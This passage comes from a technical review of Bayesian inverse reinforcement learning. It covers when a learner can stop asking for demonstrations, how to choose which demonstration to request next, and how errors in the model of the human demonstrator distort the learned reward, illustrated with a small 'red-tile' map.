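Wilson's tests also show that the rule's reliability depends heavily on the model. He aimed for a success rate of 95%. When the search used the model that had generated the test functions, 96 to 100% of the runs that stopped had found a good enough setting. When it had to estimate the model's parameters from the data, the rate fell to 88% and 92% on two sets of similar functions, and to 64% on a standard six-dimensional test problem, where a third of the runs had settled on the wrong minimum. Wilson therefore recommends cautious priors, and a large fixed budget as a backup in case the rule never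 stops the search. In *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, Wang, Wang and Wei (2026) have since derived tighter regret bounds for one popular search method, with a guarantee of the same form when the search stops.

The second source of error is the posterior's own uncertainty, the 5% chance of excessive regret that the rule accepts. Wilson makes no correction for repeated checks here because none is needed under the model. The posterior describes the true reward correctly for every possible set of demonstrations, including those at which the learner stops. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) gives the corresponding result for hypothesis tests. Posterior odds stay calibrated under any stopping rule, provided the prior does not depend on when data collection stops.

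The decision to stop must also depend only on what the learner has seen. If a demonstrator stops because they see that the learner has understood them, their stopping is evidence about the reward that the learner's posterior doesn't include.

As with a single check, this calibration holds only on average over the prior. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) describes simulations of a standard test with a true effect of fixed size. The stated odds were somewhat off even with a fixed number of observations. When the experimenters stopped as soon as the odds looked convincing, the stated odds were on average much higher than the true ones.

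On the red-tile map, checking repeatedly preserves the Bayesian guarantee but nearly doubles the error rate for people whose tile costs 4. Suppose again that all journeys start at A, with $\beta = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.95$, but let the demonstrator choose freely and allow at most ten journeys. If the tile costs 4, a learner that checks only after the tenth journey wrongly declares its demonstrations sufficient 4.9% of the time. A learner that checks after every journey does so 8.5% of the time. For example, three crossings in a row are enough for it to conclude that the tile costs 1 or 2. But if all four costs are equally common, only about 3% of its declarations are wrong, which is within the promised 5%.

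There is a way to protect every demonstrator. *Safe Testing* (2019) develops measures of evidence that keep the error rate below a chosen limit even if the experimenter stops whenever they like. A badly chosen prior makes such a test slower but doesn't invalidate it. Applied to demonstrations, the method would compare each candidate reward's likelihood $P(D \mid R)$ with the average likelihood $P(D)$, and discard the reward once

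$$\frac{P(D)}{P(D \mid R)} \ge 20.$$

If $R$ is the true reward, this ratio has an expected value of 1 after any number of demonstrations, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The learner could stop when its policy has low regret under every reward it has not discarded. If the model of the demonstrator is right, the learner would then have at most a 5% chance of falsely declaring the demonstrations sufficient, whichever reward is true and however rare that reward is. On the red-tile map, the learner discards a reward when its posterior probability falls to 1.25%, a twentieth of its 25% prior. If every journey from A is a detour, that takes 15 journeys instead of ten.

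## Choosing which demonstration to ask for next

On the red-tile map, the regret rule lets the learner stop after two detours from B, but only after ten from A. The number of demonstrations needed therefore depends on which ones the learner gets.

In active learning, the learner chooses where the next demonstration should start. It doesn't know what the demonstrator will do there, so it has to score each possible query using the current posterior. All the rules below score only the next query, because planning a series of queries is intractable.

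### Uncertainty about the policy

Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the first rule of this kind. Their learner asks for a single action in the state where it is least certain about the policy. Each reward function in the posterior implies a policy $\pi_R$, so the posterior also gives a distribution over the probability $\pi_R(a \mid s)$. Lopes and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into $K$ equal bins and write $\mu_{sa}(k)$ for the chance that this probability falls in bin $k$. The learner then asks about the state

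$$s^* = \arg\max_s \; -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a \sum_k \mu_{sa}(k)\log\mu_{sa}(k),$$

which has the highest average entropy over its actions.

In the simplest test, an agent had to find the peak of a curve at 0.15 on a line of 21 positions between −1 and 1. The first demonstrations covered only three positions at each end. The learner then asked about 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, much like repeatedly halving the interval.

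The benefit of choosing queries actively depended on how much the best action in one state indicated about the best actions in others. On a 15×15 grid where only the position of the goal was unknown, an active learner needed about a third as many demonstrated actions as one that queried at random. On a 10×10 grid where every square had its own independent reward, Lopes and colleagues found no apparent advantage. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that if the rewards allow every possible policy, knowing the best action in one state doesn't help predict the best action in any other, so the learner has to ask about every state.

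The rule can also lead the learner to ask in the wrong place, depending on which policy $\pi_R$ stands for. Bajgar and colleagues use the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's action probabilities. With $\beta = 1$ and ten bins, a learner on the red-tile map would then never ask about B. The probability of a detour from A falls in a different bin for each of the four possible costs, but at B costs of 1 and 2 share a bin, so the entropy is always higher at A. Even after three detours from A, when the learner is 98.5% sure what to do there, it would still ask about A.

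Bajgar and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a state where one action is certainly best but its reward may be 5 or 7. They score this state at 1 bit, and a state where the best action is in doubt at only 0.86. But their calculation leaves out the bins. With $\beta = 2$, the demonstrator would choose the best action in the first state with probability 0.9997 or 0.999994, depending on the reward. Both probabilities fall in the same bin, so the original rule would score that state at zero and correctly select the other one.

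Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, take $\pi_R$ to be the optimal policy. The entropy is then zero wherever the learner knows the best action, which avoids the problem at A. They still object to the rule because it ignores how likely the agent is to reach a state and how much a mistake there would lose.

Their own rule estimates how much an answer would improve the policy. Let $\pi$ be the best policy for the current mean reward. If the demonstrator takes action $a$ in state $s$, the mean reward becomes $\bar R_a$ and the best policy becomes $\pi_a$. The learner asks about the state with the largest expected gain,

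$$\sum_a P(a \mid s, D)\left[V^{\pi_a}_{\bar R_a} - V^{\pi}_{\bar R_a}\right].$$

Cohn and colleagues compared the rules on a 21×21 grid with 2,500 candidate rewards. With a discount factor of 0.2, only states near the start matter. In that setting, policy entropy did about as well as random queries, and expected gain did better. With a discount factor of 0.99, policy entropy was ahead after four and five queries, so the query that is best on its own is not always the best one to start a series with.

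Expected gain also takes more computation than policy entropy, because the learner must plan again for every possible answer. In a driving simulator, Cohn and colleagues evaluated policy entropy about 200 times faster. They got the best results for a given computing time by ranking 16 random queries by entropy, then using expected gain to choose among the highest-ranked.

### The state with the most regret at risk

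Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the value-at-risk bound to each state separately. Their method, ActiveVaR, asks about the state from which the learned policy could lose the most:

$$s^* = \arg\max_s \; \nu_\alpha\big(V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi}_R(s)\big), \qquad R \sim P(R \mid D).$$

The learner stops when this value is below a threshold in every state. That is stricter than limiting the average regret over the starting states.

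On the red-tile map, three detours from A leave a 95% value-at-risk of 0 at A and 2 at B, so the learner requests its next demonstration at B. Brown and colleagues give an example in which this rule, ActiveVaR, also avoids pointless queries. They compare it with a rule based on policy entropy on a small grid where every route from the right-hand side crosses a blue square. Both rules chose the same state for the first query. For the second, the policy-entropy rule chose another state next to a blue square, while ActiveVaR chose one next to a yellow square.

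The rule can go wrong when the loss comes from a later decision. Bajgar and colleagues describe two states in a row. In the first, one action gives a reward of 2 and the other −2, and both lead to the second state. There, one action gives 10 and the other −10, and the task ends. The learner doesn't know which action is which in either state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the 90% value-at-risk is $4 + 0.9 \times 20 = 22$ from the first state and 20 from the second, so the learner asks about the first. If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, a reliable answer about the first state lowers expected regret from 10.5 to 9.5, while one about the second would lower it to 1. The problem disappears if the demonstrator gives whole trajectories, because a trajectory from the first state shows the demonstrator's choices in both states.

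Brown and colleagues tested ActiveVaR on 8×8 grids with 48 features, where it reduced regret faster than choosing queries by policy entropy or at random. They also tested it on a simulated table-setting task, where a robot had to learn where to put a vase or a spoon. The robot considered 50 random arrangements of the other objects and asked about the one with the highest value-at-risk, measured as the distance between its placement and the right one. Over 100 trials, this produced smaller errors than asking about random arrangements.

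The advantage over random queries was largest where few states were informative. On one grid with a barrier, random queries took 3.45 times more demonstrations to bring worst-case regret below 0.01.

### Whole trajectories and the jail

Asking for single actions is convenient for the learner but may be awkward for a person. Cui and Niekum point out that people are not used to choosing the best action in one state without its context. In their method, the robot shows a trajectory and the person marks its good and bad parts. Brown and colleagues adapted ActiveVaR to choose such trajectories. It needed more queries than Cui and Niekum's method, but each took 0.01 seconds to select instead of 866.

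A driver could also simply drive for a while from a starting state chosen by the learner. Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed a rule for this in 2023. The learner predicts the demonstrator's trajectory from each starting state $s_0$ and adds up the entropy of the predicted actions along the way:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\sum_{s_t \in \tau} H\big(P(a \mid s_t, D)\big) \,\middle|\, s_0\right].$$

This action entropy is high when the learner doesn't know what the demonstrator wants. It is also high when the learner knows that several actions are equally good, because a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses among them at random.

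Bajgar and colleagues built a gridworld in which this prevents all learning. One corner is a "jail" that the agent can never leave, so its five actions there are equivalent. The entropy of the predicted action in the jail stays at $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits, the maximum for five actions, however many demonstrations the learner sees. Every step of a trajectory that starts in the jail has this maximum entropy, so the learner always requests a demonstration from there and learns nothing from it.

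### Information about the reward or about regret

The remedy is to subtract the randomness that would remain if the learner knew the reward. For a single action this gives

$$I(a; R \mid s, D) = H\big(P(a \mid s, D)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{R \mid D}\big[H\big(P(a \mid s, R)\big)\big],$$

which is the expected information gain about the reward. In the jail both terms are 2.32 bits, so the gain is zero. Bajgar and colleagues call the rule Reward-EIG and extend it to a whole trajectory $\tau$:

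$$I(\tau; R \mid s_0, D) = \mathbb{E}_{R \mid D}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \mid R, s_0}\big[\log p(\tau \mid R, s_0) - \log p(\tau \mid s_0, D)\big].$$

*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers a broader problem, in which the learner can choose any parameter of the environment, not only the starting state.

Reward-EIG suits someone who wants to know the reward itself, but some information about the reward may be useless for choosing actions. If the demonstrator on the red-tile map has crossed from A three times, another journey from A should provide 0.044 bits about the tile's cost, but only 0.019 of those bits concern whether the learner's policy is right. The rest would only help distinguish a cost of 1 from a cost of 2.

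Seeking information about the policy's regret instead can also fail. Suppose one action is known to give 0, while two others give 50 and −100 in an unknown order. A learner that maximises its average return takes the safe action. Its regret is certainly 50, so there is nothing to learn about the regret, even though one answer could remove it by revealing which action gives 50.

PAC-EIG, the second rule from Bajgar and colleagues, avoids this by comparing the learner's action with each alternative separately. The immediate regret relative to action $a$ is

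$$\max\{0,\; Q^*_R(s,a) - Q^*_R(s,\pi(s))\},$$

the value lost by taking $\pi(s)$ instead of $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. The rule sorts each of these regrets into three classes: zero, positive but below $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$, and at least $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$. Let $E$ be the full list of classes for all states and actions. The learner chooses the starting state that maximises $I(\tau; E \mid s_0, D)$.

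During learning, the agent's policy takes the action most likely to be optimal in each state. In the example with rewards of 50 and −100, the agent is uncertain which of the two risky actions has positive immediate regret, so PAC-EIG rates the query as useful.

The next table gives each rule's score on the red-tile map after three detours from A, with $\beta = 1$ and one journey per query. For PAC-EIG, the regret threshold is small enough that any wrong choice counts as a large regret.

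| Rule | Score at A | Score at B | Next query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy entropy, Boltzmann probabilities in ten bins | 0.969 bits | 0.963 bits | A |
| Expected gain in value | 0.09 | 0.19 | B |
| Value-at-risk, 95% level | 0 | 2 | B |
| Action entropy | 0.44 bits | 0.93 bits | B |
| Reward-EIG | 0.15 bits | 0.41 bits | B |
| PAC-EIG | 0.15 bits | 0.41 bits | B |

Either information gain is quick to compute once the learner has samples from the posterior. For PAC-EIG, the learner groups samples with the same $E$ and averages the demonstrator's action probabilities within each group. This grouping may not work as intended on larger maps. A grid with 64 states and five actions requires 256 comparisons, and Bajgar and colleagues used 250 posterior samples for it. If nearly every sample has a different $E$, nearly every group contains one sample and the estimate is almost the same as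 for Reward-EIG.

### Why the queries come to an end

Bajgar and colleagues prove that a learner using the PAC-EIG rule will eventually meet the stopping criterion, a regret below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof has three parts.

First, if no policy meets the target, at least one state must be doubtful. Discounted immediate regrets along a path sum to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest one, so a policy with a regret of at least $\varepsilon$ must have an immediate regret of at least $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ in some state. When no policy meets the target, the current policy has more than a $\delta$ chance of such an immediate regret. Since there are $|S|$ states, at least one of them must have a chance of $\delta/|S|$ or more.

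Next, observing the demonstrator in that state must provide some information. The learner's action is the one most likely to be optimal, so it has at least a $1/|A|$ chance of being right. If it is right, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses it at least as often as any alternative. If some alternative is better by $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$, the demonstrator chooses that alternative at least $e^{\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$ times as often. The two cases predict different behaviour, and the difference guarantees an expected gain of at least

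$$I_{\min} = \frac{\delta\left(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)^2}{4|A|^2(|A|-1)^3|S|}.$$

Finally, there are $|S||A|(|A|-1)$ comparisons across all possible policies, with three classes each, so the learner's initial entropy is at most $\log(3)|S||A|(|A|-1)$. Dividing this by $I_{\min}$ gives the bound on the expected number of queries.

In the earlier example of an 8×8 grid with four actions, the initial entropy is at most 844 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the guaranteed gain per query is only $3.5 \times 10^{-10}$ nats. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the bound of about 2.4 trillion queries. For small $\varepsilon$, halving the permitted regret roughly quadruples this bound.

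The bound is this large because it assumes the worst case at every step, with the risk spread evenly over all the states, each mistake barely large enough to matter, and each query resolving only one comparison. Bajgar and colleagues suggest counting only the states the agent can reach within about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which would help on large maps.

They also describe their theorem as the first such guarantee for active inverse reinforcement learning with imperfect demonstrators. Melo and Lopes had proved a related result in 2013, for a finite list of $N$ candidate rewards and a demonstrator who is equally likely to make any of the possible mistakes in a state. Their learner identifies the correct policy with probability above $1-\delta$ after

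$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{N}{\delta}$$

queries, where $\lambda$ depends on the demonstrator's error rate and on how well a query can divide the candidates. The number of queries grows very slowly with the length of the list.

But the proof requires that any two states be linked by a chain of states in which the best action changes under only one candidate at each step. Melo and Lopes note that this condition fails if the candidates allow every possible policy. The bound also becomes infinite if the same action is best everywhere under some candidate. For example, going round is best everywhere when the penalty for the red tile is 8. The later theorem needs neither condition and covers Boltzmann-rational demonstrators with continuous rewards.

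### Comparisons in gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues compared the rules in three kinds of gridworld, with 16 random instances of each. The simulated demonstrators were Boltzmann-rational, and the learner knew $\beta$.

| Gridworld | One demonstration | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6×6 with a jail, β = 4 | A whole trajectory | Both information rules led to an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 instances; action entropy always chose the jail |
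| 10×10 with two starting states, β = 4 | One action | A weighted version of PAC-EIG reached zero regret by query 50; Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR had higher regret |
| 8×8 with every state a possible start, β = 2 | One action | Reward-EIG, PAC-EIG and ActiveVaR did about equally well, and better than policy entropy and action entropy |

For the 10×10 worlds, which have 100 states and five actions, the theorem's bound is about $9 \times 10^{12}$ queries, but the learner met the target of $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$ by query 50.

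The rule that did so well there differs slightly from the one in the theorem. It multiplies the immediate regret in each state by the expected discounted number of visits to that state under the learned policy. With only two starting states, much of the map hardly matters, and the weighting directs queries to the states that matter more. Plain PAC-EIG performed about as well as Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR.

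On the 8×8 maps, where the agent could start anywhere, the information rules had no clear advantage over ActiveVaR. Bajgar and colleagues call ActiveVaR a strong option despite their objection to it. Action entropy improved little after about 50 queries, even without a jail, because the learner kept asking about states where several actions were similarly good.

### Savings when the learner also decides when to stop

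In the gridworld and driving environments, Trinh and colleagues used ActiveVaR to choose which states to demonstrate and their own rules to decide when to stop. Compared with choosing states at random, ActiveVaR reduced the proportion of states the learner needed demonstrated by 12.95% when the stopping rule limited regret and by 13.24% when it required an improvement over a baseline. The learner's decisions to stop were as accurate as with randomly chosen states.

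This reduction is modest compared with the drop of over 60% in their user study, where participants chose the states themselves but also taught different reward functions. A person who knows the reward can pick a state that reveals it, while the learner has to guess which states will.

### Active learning with an approximate posterior

Repeated MCMC sampling limits these methods to small problems. In the 10×10 worlds, updating the posterior took about five minutes per query. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues therefore tested whether QVIRL, their faster variational method, gives uncertainty estimates good enough for choosing queries.

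On random gridworlds, the learner used Reward-EIG to choose up to 30 starting states and received a five-step trajectory from each. It did nearly as well with QVIRL as with ValueWalk, which relies on MCMC, but with AVRIL it stopped improving after ten queries. AVRIL provides no distribution over Q-values, so the experimenters had to sample rewards from its posterior and solve the planning problem for each one. Even then, its uncertainty estimates did not change enough in response to new demonstrations to guide the next query.

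They then used QVIRL in Lunar Lander, where the state is continuous and no accurate posterior was available for comparison. The learner began with one complete trajectory. For each query, it chose one of 100 starting states taken from the demonstrator's flights and received the next ten steps. Over ten runs, both Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR did substantially better than random queries.

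## When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

The guarantees behind the stopping rules all depend on the learner's model of the demonstrator being right. The posterior over reward functions doesn't account for the chance that the model is wrong, so a learner can pass its own sufficiency test even when its policy has high regret.

Suppose the red tile has a penalty of 4, so the agent should go round from A and cross from B. The person demonstrating has $\beta = 1$, but the learner assumes $\beta = 3$. This person goes round by mistake on 12% of journeys from B, whereas a person with $\beta = 3$ would do so on only about one in 400. If the first journey is one of these mistakes, the learner therefore becomes 99.8% sure, wrongly, that the penalty is 8. The regret rule, with a threshold of 0.3 and a confidence level of 95%, then lets it stop with a policy that always goes round, which is worse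 than acting at random.

With the correct $\beta$, the same detour raises the learner's confidence to only 86%, so it requests another journey. It would make the same error only after two detours in a row, which happens 1.4% of the time. The learner with the wrong $\beta$ would probably have recovered if it had requested one more journey, since a crossing would have made costs of 4 and 8 equally likely again.

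Assuming a low $\beta$ is often cautious, but it can mislead the learner. Suppose the learner assumes $\beta = 0.3$ and every journey starts at A, where this person goes round the tile 73% of the time. The learner would expect detours on 57% of journeys if the tile costs 4 and on 82% if it costs 8, and the second figure fits better. After 200 journeys with 146 detours, the learner is 99.7% sure that the tile costs 8, and on average each further journey from A makes it more certain. One journey from B would typically cancel the effect of about fifteen from A.

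### Tests with noisy demonstrations

Brown and Niekum tested how their regret bound depends on the rationality coefficient $c$ in gridworlds where the demonstrator took an optimal action 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. The bounds became tighter as $c$ increased. For $c$ above 1 and up to 10, they were still highly accurate, and tighter than the worst-case feature-count bound. At $c = 50$, they were often below the true regret.

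Earlier researchers had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrators, so 50 was not an unusual choice. But such a high value makes mistakes almost impossible under the model. If an action's Q-value is 0.5 below the best, a demonstrator with $c = 50$ is 70 billion times as likely to choose the best action. A single random action can therefore outweigh everything else the learner has seen. No value of $c$ describes this demonstrator exactly, because its random actions are as likely to be disastrous as harmless, whereas a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator rarely makes serious mistakes.

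Trinh and colleagues tested the stopping decision in a small experiment that varied the share of suboptimal demonstrations. The learner's decisions were more than 95% accurate until about 30% of demonstrations were suboptimal. False positives, where the learner stops with a policy that isn't good enough, rose faster but stayed below 5% until about 20% were suboptimal. The participants in their user study made few enough mistakes to fall within that range.

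Less reassuringly, the number of demonstrations the learner asked for showed no clear trend as the noise increased, staying within about 6% across all noise levels. A learner that recognised its demonstrator as unreliable should have asked for more, but this one used the same model of the demonstrator throughout, so it stopped with worse policies. The errors were also random, so they partly cancelled out, whereas people tend to repeat the same mistake.

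### Which errors a learner can survive

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in the model are harmless when data are unlimited. Their learner is given the demonstrator's exact policy in every state and picks a reward function under which its model would produce that policy. They ask whether this reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one.

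With enough data and no restriction on the reward, a learner that assumes the Boltzmann model still finds the optimal policy if, in every state, the demonstrator takes every action with nonzero probability and takes the optimal actions most often. Any policy that gives every action nonzero probability is the softmax of some set of Q-values, and every set of Q-values belongs to some reward function. The learner therefore finds Q-values that are highest for the most frequent action, which is the optimal one. The demonstrator with 20% random actions satisfies the condition, so even a learner with $c = 50$ would find the right policy. The bounds failed because the learner had to compute them from a few demonstrations.

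A stricter requirement is that the learned reward rank all policies correctly, not only the best ones. The Boltzmann model is then robust only to a wrong $\beta$. A model that assumes a perfect demonstrator is not robust to any error under either requirement.

This result is consistent with the red-tile example, where a wrong $\beta$ led to the wrong policy. In the theorem, the learner can make up for a wrong $\beta$ by rescaling the whole reward, but on the map it cannot, because the weight on length is fixed. The learner on the map also saw behaviour only at A. With journeys from both places, no cost of the tile could reproduce the observed behaviour at $\beta = 0.3$, so the theorem would not apply.

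None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In the earlier example with states X and Y, two rewards led to the same behaviour at a discount factor of 0.5 but to opposite policies at 0.9. A learner that fits rewards using the wrong discount factor has no basis for choosing between two such rewards.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that a small error in the assumed discount factor can cause a large error in the learned reward. They measure the distance between two rewards after removing differences in scale and shaping, so that 0 means the same ranking of policies and 1 means opposite preferences. However small the error in the discount factor, the learned reward can be at a distance of 0.5 from the true reward, which means the two are nearly unrelated.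 The same holds for errors in the transition probabilities. For the Boltzmann model, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can also raise the distance almost to 1.

That last result is less worrying if the goal is low regret. Suppose A were the only starting place on the map. Costs of 2.99 and 3.01 would lead to almost identical behaviour but opposite optimal actions, so the distance between them would be 1. Yet choosing the wrong action would lose only 0.01. Like normalised regret, the distance does not reflect how strong a preference is.

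### Learning from people with false beliefs

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they also begin with a negative theorem. When actions are continuous, for any data set and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator arbitrarily close to the model who makes the learner's squared error more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the probabilities of exactly the actions that appear in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice.

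Their positive theorem assumes that the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters $\theta$, with a constant $k > 0$ that measures how sharply it curves. The expected squared error of the learned parameters $\tilde\theta$ is then at most proportional to the error in the model:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{k}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big],$$

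where $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's true policy, $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed one, both under the true parameters $\theta^*$, and the states are those the demonstrator visits. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit on the error.

Hong and colleagues also bound the right-hand side for particular biases, but these bounds are loose. If there are four actions, rewards are at most 1, and the model uses a discount factor of 0.90 when the demonstrator's is 0.91, the bound on the divergence is 8.9 nats. The divergence is never more than 1.4 nats for a model that assigns equal probability to all four actions, so the bound gives no information here.

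Their experiments are more useful. In gridworlds, they simulated demonstrators who underestimated the chance of slipping, or who cared too little about later rewards. In Lunar Lander, where the unknown parameter was the position of the landing pad, they simulated demonstrators who misjudged the engine or were still learning. They also collected flights from 10 people, who didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. In every case, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the model of the demonstrator got closer to the demonstrator's real behaviour.

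Skalse and Abate object that the theorem assumes a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack, and that nobody knows how often the concavity condition holds. Each experiment also had only one unknown parameter, which leaves little room for a wrong model to produce a completely different explanation. A robot with a short list of well-understood features is closer to these experiments than to the worst cases in the theorems. But the experiments used a single best-fitting reward, so they don't show whether a posterior would have been wide enough to keep the learner from stopping.

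### Options the demonstrator never considered

A learner compares what a person did with the options it assumes they had, and that assumption can be wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

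The same thing can happen on the red-tile map. Suppose the tile costs 8, but the person doesn't know there is a way round from B, so they cross every time. After twenty crossings, the learner is 95% sure the tile costs 1 or 2, and it stops with a policy that crosses from both places. The regret is 3.5, the highest in the table of regrets.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four gridworlds, where each demonstration was a whole trajectory and the person always gave the best one they knew of. They measured how much return the robot lost compared with one that knew the person's real options. A negative loss means the wrong assumption happened to help.

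| Options the robot assumed | Who had the best option | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only some of the person's real options | Both | 0.04 |
| All of the person's options and others | Both | −0.04 |
| Some in common, some different | Both | −0.001 |
| All of the person's options and others | Only the robot's list | 0.228 |
| Some in common, some different | Only the robot's list | 2.059 |

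The median loss was zero in every row, so most errors did not change the robot's behaviour. The large average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, of up to 24.7. In the worst cases, the person chose the best of several bad trajectories, but it was the worst trajectory on the robot's list, so the robot concluded that the person wanted the opposite of what they wanted.

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list of assumed options, which makes the last row less likely. That would not help on the red-tile map, where the learner goes wrong because it includes an option that the person doesn't know about. The opposite error is easier to notice, because if the person does something that isn't on the robot's list, the robot can detect that its model is wrong and fall back on a safe policy.

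### Demonstrators who are still learning

The standard likelihood also assumes that the demonstrator's policy stays the same, which is doubtful for someone who has just started using an unfamiliar controller. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated demonstrators who learned a 5×5 gridworld by trial and error. Each of the 25 possible reward functions had a prior probability of 4%. After 181 trajectories, an inference algorithm that treated the demonstrator as already expert gave the true reward a probability barely above 4%. The earliest trajectories were the most misleading.

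A learner that models how the demonstrator learns does much better, even when it gets some details wrong. Giles and Chan varied a setting that controls how the simulated demonstrator learns from delayed rewards. When the setting's true value was 0.5, a learner that assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%.

Watching someone learn can even reveal more than watching an expert. Suppose two buttons each produce an apple or a banana with equal probability. An expert has no reason to prefer either button, so we can't infer their tastes from their choices. But if a beginner who doesn't know the odds gets an apple and presses the same button again, they probably like apples. The usual algorithms assume an expert demonstrator, so the simplest precaution when using them is to let people practise before recording their demonstrations, as many experimenters already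 do.

### Missing features and wrong priors

Trinh and colleagues assume that the robot and the demonstrator share the same features, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. When it fails, extra demonstrations can make matters worse. Suppose the tile has a penalty of 4, but the way round from A passes a garden that the person values at 4 and that is not among the learner's features. The person now goes round from A 99.3% of the time, which is exactly the rate the learner's model predicts for a tile with a penalty of 8. If every journey starts at A, the learner will usually stop after ten detours with a policy that always goes round, although it should cross from B. A thousand more journeys from A would only make it more confident in that policy.

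A prior causes similar trouble if it rules out the truth. Suppose the tile costs 4 but the learner's list contains only 1, 2 and 8. With $\beta = 1$ and all journeys from A, the learner becomes increasingly certain that the cost is 2, the best fit on its list. It then crosses from both places, with a normalised regret of 0.67. If the prior had given 4 a probability of 1%, about eight journeys would typically have made it as probable as 2. A low but nonzero prior probability therefore does lasting harm only if the learner stops before the demonstrations can correct it.

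Brown and Niekum used only a uniform prior in their tests and left the effect of other priors to future work. Even a uniform prior over the weights rules out every reward that depends on a feature the designer left out.

### Can behaviour separate preferences from mistakes?

The learner could try to avoid these problems by inferring the person's biases along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone isn't enough for this, however much of it the learner sees. They divide any explanation of behaviour into a reward and a planner, a rule for turning a reward into actions. Many different pairs of reward and planner produce exactly the same behaviour.

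On the red-tile map, a person with $\beta = 1$ who dislikes distance and red tiles behaves exactly like a person with $\beta = -1$ who enjoys both. A negative $\beta$ means that the person tends to pick the action they like least. A third person might have no preferences and go round from A out of habit. Unlike the ambiguity that remains when the model is right, this ambiguity affects regret, because the first two people would want the robot to do opposite things.

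Armstrong and Mindermann prove that when several explanations fit a person's behaviour equally well, preferring the simplest doesn't solve the problem of choosing between them. Any pair of planner and reward that reproduces the behaviour must be at least about as complex as the behaviour. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than that, such as a perfectly rational planner with a reward for doing whatever the person does. A realistic account of someone's preferences and biases is probably more complex, so a preference for simplicity would tend to favour the absurd explanations.

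The argument shows that the learner needs an assumption that doesn't come from the behaviour. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning assumes that $\beta$ is positive, which rules out a person who picks what they like least. This is reasonable for most people in most tasks, but it doesn't help with someone who wrongly believes that there is no way round.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews two other approaches, both of which bring in more evidence. Some researchers build in known human biases, such as risk aversion or discounting that falls steeply at first and then levels off. Chan and colleagues (2021) found that a wrong model of such biases can cause large errors in the learned reward, and that improving the model reduces those errors. Other researchers try to learn the biases from data. Shah and colleagues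 (2019) did this by learning the model of behaviour and the reward in separate steps, but met serious practical difficulties. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the biases is hard without prior knowledge of them.

### Estimating how reliable the demonstrator is

A wrong $\beta$ is the easiest of these errors to fix, because the learner can include $\beta$ in the posterior. Suppose the learner in the opening example had considered $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 3$ equally likely. After the first detour from B, it would have been 93% sure that the tile costs 8, just short of the 95% it needs, and it would have asked for another journey. Brown and Niekum point to a method that estimates $\beta$ from many demonstrations of varying quality, but they consider it an open question whether a similar method works with only a few demonstrations of similar quality.

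Estimating $\beta$ can also hide other errors. In the garden example, suppose the learner sees many journeys from both A and B. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, no cost fits both sets of journeys, which is a sign that something is wrong. If $\beta$ is free and the tile can have any cost, then $\beta = 2.33$ and a cost of 5.14 fit both sets perfectly. The resulting policy happens to be right on this map, but the learner has the wrong cost, overestimates the person's reliability and has no sign that it has missed the garden.

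Trinh and colleagues suggest a calibration stage, in which the person first does a task whose reward the learner already knows. For example, the person could choose twenty times between two white routes that differ in length by 2. Someone with $\beta = 1$ has a 92% chance of taking the longer route at least once, and someone with $\beta = 3$ only a 5% chance. Such a task could also expose consistent biases, like a tendency to misjudge distances. But the result carries over only if the person is equally reliable in the real task. This is not safe to assume, because participants in the user study made mistakes at different rates in the gridworld and the driving task.

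### Checking predictions

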